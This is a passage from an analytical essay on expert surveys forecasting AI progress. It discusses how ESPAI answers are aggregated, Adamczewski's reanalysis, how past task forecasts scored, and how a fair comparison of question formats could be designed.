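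An answer of 0% for all three years is even less informative. Many gamma curves stay near zero for 40 years, and the answer gives no basis for choosing among them. Such answers are common for FAOL. In Adamczewski's summary of the raw answers, the 15th percentile for FAOL within 50 years is 0%, so at least 15% of the people who gave probabilities must have entered 0% for 50 years, the longest horizon on the form.

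The problem is smaller for respondents who name years, because giving a year for 90% implies that *p* is at least 90%. Researchers could ask everyone else for *p* directly with one extra question.

All this probably matters little for the 2047 HLMI date, which falls within the years on the form, but a great deal for FAOL. Using the original method, Adamczewski calculated that the average FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843. That date depends far more on the tails of the fitted curves than on what respondents wrote.

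### One very late answer

Adamczewski also questions the averaging. An analyst can instead take the median across respondents, the middle probability at each year. The difference can be shown with three hypothetical researchers, A, B and C, who put the 50% date 10, 20 and 1,000 years away.

| Years from now | A | B | C | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 30% | 0% | 27% | 30% |
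| 20 | 80% | 50% | 0% | 43% | 50% |
| 30 | 90% | 70% | 0% | 53% | 70% |
| 40 | 95% | 80% | 0% | 58% | 80% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83% | 100% |

The median reaches 50% after 20 years, and the average reaches it after about 27. C's answer delays the average by some years, but both figures would be the same if C had said 10,000 years instead of 1,000. Averaging the three 50% dates would be useless because C's answer would dominate the result, which is 343 years, or 3,343 if C says 10,000.

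At higher probabilities, the two methods give very different dates. The median reaches 80% after 40 years, but the average takes almost 1,000 because it can't pass 67% until C, one of the three respondents, begins to give HLMI some chance. Sceptical answers like C's are also roughly why the 80% date for FAOL is in the 29th century.

Taking the median probability at each year gives the same curve as taking the median year at each probability. Adamczewski got the same result both ways and suspected a theorem, but had not proved it. It can be proved for an odd number of people whose curves rise steadily. The median probability reaches 50% by a given year exactly when more than half of the curves have reached 50% by then, which is also exactly when the median of their 50% dates has arrived.

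In the survey, the mean probability of FAOL is above the median for early dates and below it for distant ones. Most respondents give FAOL almost no chance in the next few decades, but a minority give it a high chance and raise the mean. Among those who gave probabilities for FAOL within 20 years, the mean was 12.3% and the median 2%. For dates centuries away, most respondents are nearly certain, and the remaining sceptics lower the mean. The median curve is therefore steeper, which makes the group look more confident about the timing.

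Neither method is clearly right. The average takes account of everybody, including the sceptics, but it hardly changes when an extreme view becomes more extreme. If two people say 1% and 10%, their average is 5.5%, and if the first says 0.1% instead, it only falls to 5.05%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the odds together and takes the root. It gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Adamczewski couldn't use this on ESPAI, because in nearly every year some of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single one of these determines the result for the whole group. To get round this, he capped the extreme values. The geometric mean looked much like the ordinary average when he raised every probability below 10% to 10% and lowered every one above 90% to 90%. He considers that a drastic cap for a survey that asks people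 for their 10% and 90% dates.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In December 2024, AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduced Adamczewski's report and new open-source code. The older analysis relied on notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. Adamczewski made four changes: he used more flexible curves, took the median instead of the average, merged the HLMI and FAOL answers, and showed how widely respondents disagreed.

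| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His run of the original method puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, six years before the published date.)

The flexible curves pass exactly through all three of a person's points. Using them changed the combined result very little, and so did using a better measure of closeness or several other families of curves. This surprised Adamczewski a little, because some of the gamma curves fitted badly. He suggests that the many acceptable fits outweigh the poor ones. The method behind his curves is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so that others can repeat the analysis.

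Taking the median had a large effect, mainly on the 20% and 80% dates. When he kept HLMI and FAOL separate, his 50% dates were very similar to the original ones. For the 80% date in the table, merging the two groups by averaging could only have given a date between 2110 and 2843, but the combined date is 2103, earlier than either.

Merging the milestones explains most of the move from 2047 to 2073. As a rough check, we can use the dates above to draw each of the two original curves with straight lines between its points, then average the two with equal weight. This average reaches 50% in about 2080. The real curves flatten as they rise, so their average would reach 50% somewhat earlier, close to 2073, even without using the median or the flexible curves.

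Showing how much respondents disagree doesn't change any dates, but Adamczewski is more confident in this improvement than in any of the others. The middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. The earlier papers drew a narrow band around the average curve, which some readers may have mistaken for the range of expert opinion. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, so it gets thinner as more people respond, even if they disagree as much as before. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

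For FAOL in 2080 and 2100, the fitted curves form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so an average of around 40% describes almost nobody's view. Some of this spread comes from the questions, because the chart combines people who named years with people who gave probabilities. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided.

He advises against quoting a single year. His preferred short summary is that experts think it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, but probable (80%) by 2103. If even that is too long, he would say that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103".

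Quoting a range is clearly better than quoting one year, but this range depends heavily on using the median, and Adamczewski rates his confidence in that choice as "very low". On the same straight-line estimate, the average of the two original curves is about 34% in 2048, not 20%, and a little over 60% in 2103, not 80%. Using averages would therefore give a much wider 20%-to-80% range from the same answers. The shortest version also sounds more certain than it is, since it leaves a 40% chance that the date falls outside the range.

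### Should the two milestones be merged?

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question, because their definitions should in principle lead to the same date. AI Impacts already merges the answers of people who named years with those of people who gave probabilities, even though the two groups' answers differ. It seems inconsistent to merge answers across that framing effect but not across the one between HLMI and FAOL.

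He also argues that publishing two dates doesn't make readers consider both. He looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL: six gave only HLMI, and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that the literature largely omits the later FAOL date, which a merged date would at least take into account.

However, the HLMI and FAOL questions ask about different milestones under different assumptions, unlike the two framings of the HLMI question. Only the HLMI group assumes that science continues without major disruption, so a merged curve mixes conditional and unconditional forecasts and can't be clearly interpreted as either. If respondents also misread one of the questions, as the size of the gap suggests, the merged result is better than the faulty answer but worse than the sound one.

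The weighting is also a choice. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to make the two groups count equally. Counting every respondent once would probably bring the merged date forward by about a decade, based on the straight-line estimate. There is no principled reason to prefer either weighting, because the group sizes reflect how AI Impacts divided its sample, not how many researchers favour each definition.

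The merged date, 2073, is most useful as a warning to people who would otherwise quote only 2047. It shouldn't replace the separate dates, because a reader who sees only 2073 can't tell that it lies between two answers more than sixty years apart. Adamczewski agrees that the separate dates should remain available.

### The 2024 round

Adamczewski wrote that AI Impacts planned to use his code for later rounds. The code can run either the original method or his own, so we can't tell from this how AI Impacts combined the 2024 answers. Portfolio gives separate HLMI and FAOL dates for that round, which doesn't follow his advice to merge the two. It is unclear whether those dates come from an average curve or a median.

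The choice of method probably matters little for the 50% dates, since the two methods nearly agreed in 2023. But the HLMI date moved by only five years between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, and a change of method could account for a year or two of that. A 20% or 80% date from the 2024 round would be much harder to compare with earlier ones without knowing which method produced it.

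## Is any way of asking known to be more accurate?

Nobody knows yet. After the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether asking for a year or asking for a probability gives more accurate forecasts. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues ask future researchers to find out which format is the most accurate and best calibrated. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.)

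The HLMI forecasts can't soon show which format is more accurate, because their 50% dates are about 2040 in one format and 2057 in the other. Even the arrival of HLMI would provide little evidence, because a single event can't show whether 50% or 35% was the better forecast. ESPAI's narrower tasks are more useful because there are dozens of them, respondents forecast their dates in both formats, and many of those dates have passed.

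### How the task forecasts turned out

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compared ESPAI's forecasts for 32 tasks with what AI had achieved. The table shows ten of the tasks, with the years by which the typical respondent gave AI a 50% chance of achieving them.

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Achieved, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
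| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Provide telephone banking as well as a human | 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a human | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
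| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |

The 2016 forecasts did well. In Alexander's full list, eleven tasks had a 50% date of 2023 or earlier, and AI had achieved five of them, about the number to expect from 50% forecasts. The worst miss was Angry Birds, which respondents had been 90% sure AI would master by 2022.

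Levermore (2023) calculated a Brier score for the same forecasts in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Levermore judged that AI had achieved ten of the 32 tasks by February 2023, when about nine were expected. The forecasts scored 0.21.

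Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share of tasks that AI did achieve, would have matched the respondents' score of 0.21. Nobody could have known that share in 2016, but the comparison suggests that respondents judged the overall pace better than they judged which tasks would come first. They did have some idea of the order, since the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore randomly reassigned their forecasts among the tasks. However, he tried only one shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27.

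Respondents in the 2022 round forecast the same tasks and did badly. Alexander counts nine tasks that AI achieved earlier than they expected and none that it achieved later. For eight of the nine, respondents had given AI less than a 10% chance of succeeding so soon. AI had achieved some of the tasks, including poker, before the survey, and respondents may have found it odd to be asked about them. But ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and achieved five more, which the typical respondent had expected to take four to ten years.

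Alexander suggests that respondents name a number of years away that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if respondents had always named the same wait. Grace and colleagues likewise report that 15 of 18 tasks had later dates in the newer rounds than in 2016. If respondents choose their dates this way, the accuracy of a round depends heavily on when surveyors hold it.

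### What a laboratory "could" do

Levermore and Alexander agree on 31 of the 32 tasks and differ on the history essay, which Alexander counts as achieved in 2023 but Levermore does not. Much doubt remains even where they agree, because ESPAI counts a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year.

A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but a feasible task may lack one because a laboratory succeeded in secret or because none has tried. Angry Birds may be such a task, since companies with large computing budgets have little reason to spend them on it. StarCraft is harder to judge. In *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Vinyals and colleagues reported that DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. That falls short of beating the best, and experts could reasonably disagree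 about whether another year of work would have closed the gap.

Levermore handled this by allowing a year for the work, comparing what laboratories had publicly done 6.5 years after the survey with what respondents had predicted for 5.5 years. He considers his count of achieved tasks conservative and thinks the true number could be from 7 to 15. An undercount also affects the comparison of formats, because every feasible task that judges record as "not achieved" favours the format that gives lower probabilities.

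A verdict on a single task can also change the score. Two days after publishing, Levermore changed his verdicts on StarCraft and on AI explaining its moves in a game, and the score rose from 0.19 to 0.21. The whole change must have come from the second verdict, because he had counted the StarCraft forecast as 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the task is achieved. He had counted the forecast about explaining moves as 10%, which scores 0.01 if the task isn't achieved and 0.81 if it is.

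### Has anyone scored the two formats separately?

Apparently, no way of asking is known to be more accurate. Levermore scored only the people who named years. The others gave probabilities for dates at least ten years after the survey, and the nearest of those dates was still three years away in 2023. Alexander's 2016 dates match Levermore's medians almost exactly, so they seem to come from the same half of the sample.

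The ten-year mark passed in the summer of 2026, so judges can now check the probabilities that respondents gave for it without fitting curves. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey may be better for this, because its shorter horizons have also passed and a task counts as achieved only if somebody does it publicly.

Levermore ran a rough substitute for the missing comparison. He rescored the forecasts as if respondents had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, which is close to the average difference between the formats for HLMI in 2016. The score worsened from 0.21 to 0.27. When he instead divided every wait by 1.5, it worsened to 0.29. This seems to favour asking for years over asking for probabilities, and to show that even earlier dates would have scored worse.

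However, much of the difference comes from rounding. Levermore had three points for each task and rounded down to the nearest one, so a task with a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10 counted as 10% after 5.5 years. Drawing straight lines between the points gives scores of about 0.22 for the actual forecasts, 0.23 for the later ones and 0.25 for the earlier ones. The gap between the actual and later forecasts is then smaller than the change a single disputed verdict can cause.

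Real answers also don't differ between formats by a constant factor. Levermore could compare the formats at ten years for ten tasks. The forecasts of people who gave probabilities were later for five tasks, the same for three and earlier for two.

### Recent forecasts that were too slow

In the fourth wave of LEAP, in late 2025, panelists predicted the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level expected for 2030, after the survey closed. The Institute concludes that recent results suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. However, a reader commented below the report that the hard set had only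 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five where the median forecast for 2026 implied about two.

Another LEAP question used METR's measure of the longest software task AI can complete with 80% success, where length is the time a human expert would need. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the best result had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase expected by the end of the year.

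Older forecasts erred in the same direction. In the tournament that Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, participants gave probabilities for several AI results that have since occurred. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which domain experts had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three benchmarks, the average was 24.6% for experts and 9.7% for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

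Forecasters don't always underestimate AI, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the median forecasts as mostly good. The median for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On the security benchmark Cybench, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, forecasters expected 60%. Epoch AI first recorded the result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error.

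People can dispute an outcome even when a benchmark measures it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a LEAP result from February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, by 2028. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from 2024, while the machines had kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

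### Do these misses favour asking for years?

If experts keep underestimating AI, the format that gives earlier dates seems more accurate, and for near milestones in programming and mathematics it probably is at present. But none of these recent studies compared formats. LEAP's panelists, for example, predicted a score or a task length for a given year. Their forecasts were too cautious, but we don't know whether a different question would have made them less so.

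Suppose a question format only makes everyone halve the number of years they would otherwise give. That format would score better on nearly every milestone in a decade when AI advances faster than experts expect, and worse in a slow decade, even though the respondents would know no more about AI. ESPAI's record shows how much the period matters, since much the same questions produced good forecasts in 2016 and poor ones in 2022.

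The 2022 tournament also covered technologies that progressed more slowly than forecasters expected. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while experts had predicted 600,000. If surveyors had tested the two formats on these questions, the format that makes people expect slower progress would have been more accurate.

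Levermore thought that AI had advanced faster in text and coding than the 2016 respondents expected, but more slowly in games and robotics. The slowest areas determine when HLMI arrives, so a question format that produces accurate forecasts of coding milestones may produce inaccurate forecasts of HLMI. It's also unclear whether good short-range forecasters are good at long-range forecasts. In the tournament, accuracy on the questions with known outcomes had almost no correlation with what people believed about risks by 2100, so we can't use it to decide whose long-range estimates to trust.

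### What a decisive test would need

ESPAI already assigns question formats at random, which a decisive test would require. Such a test would also need milestones that anyone can check, each with a public benchmark or event, a threshold, a deadline and a named judge. "AI scores at least 50% on this fixed set of problems by 31 December 2029" is much easier to resolve than "a laboratory could do it". The deadlines should range from one year to perhaps twenty, to show whether a format's advantage shrinks or reverses as the deadline gets further away. The milestones should cover fields where progress is slow as well as those where it is fast.

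An example from the 2016 survey shows how the scoring would work. People who named years typically gave AI a 50% chance of being able to write a US top-40 song within 10 years, while people who gave probabilities typically said 27.5%. If judges decide AI could do this by 2026, the Brier scores are (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 and (1 − 0.275)² ≈ 0.53. If they decide it couldn't, the scores are 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.275² ≈ 0.08.

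| Format | Forecast for 2026 | Score if feasible | Score if not feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a year | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Asked for a probability | 27.5% | 0.53 | 0.08 |

One song therefore shows only which group's forecast happened to be closer to the outcome. Over many tasks with these same two forecasts, the people who named years would have the better average score if AI achieved more than about 39% of the tasks, the midpoint between 27.5% and 50%. If the true share were 50%, it would take about 80 independent tasks for the expected difference in scores to be twice its standard error. ESPAI has fewer than 40 tasks, and they aren't independent, because a single advance such as ChatGPT can achieve five of them at once. Surveyors would need more milestones, preferably spread over several periods, because adding respondents wouldn't solve this problem.

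Studies that compare question formats should score the combined forecast as well as individual answers, because surveys publish the combined forecast. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. A format that makes individuals less accurate could still give a better median if their errors cancel out.

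The analysis should also separate a format's overall bias toward early or late dates from how well its answers show which milestones will come sooner. If forecasts given as probabilities are too late by a constant factor, an analyst can estimate that factor from one set of milestones, correct the remaining forecasts and compare the formats again. If asking for years is no longer more accurate after the correction, surveyors could use either format and adjust the dates. If it is still more accurate, that format helps respondents judge which milestones will come sooner, which would be a much better reason to prefer it.
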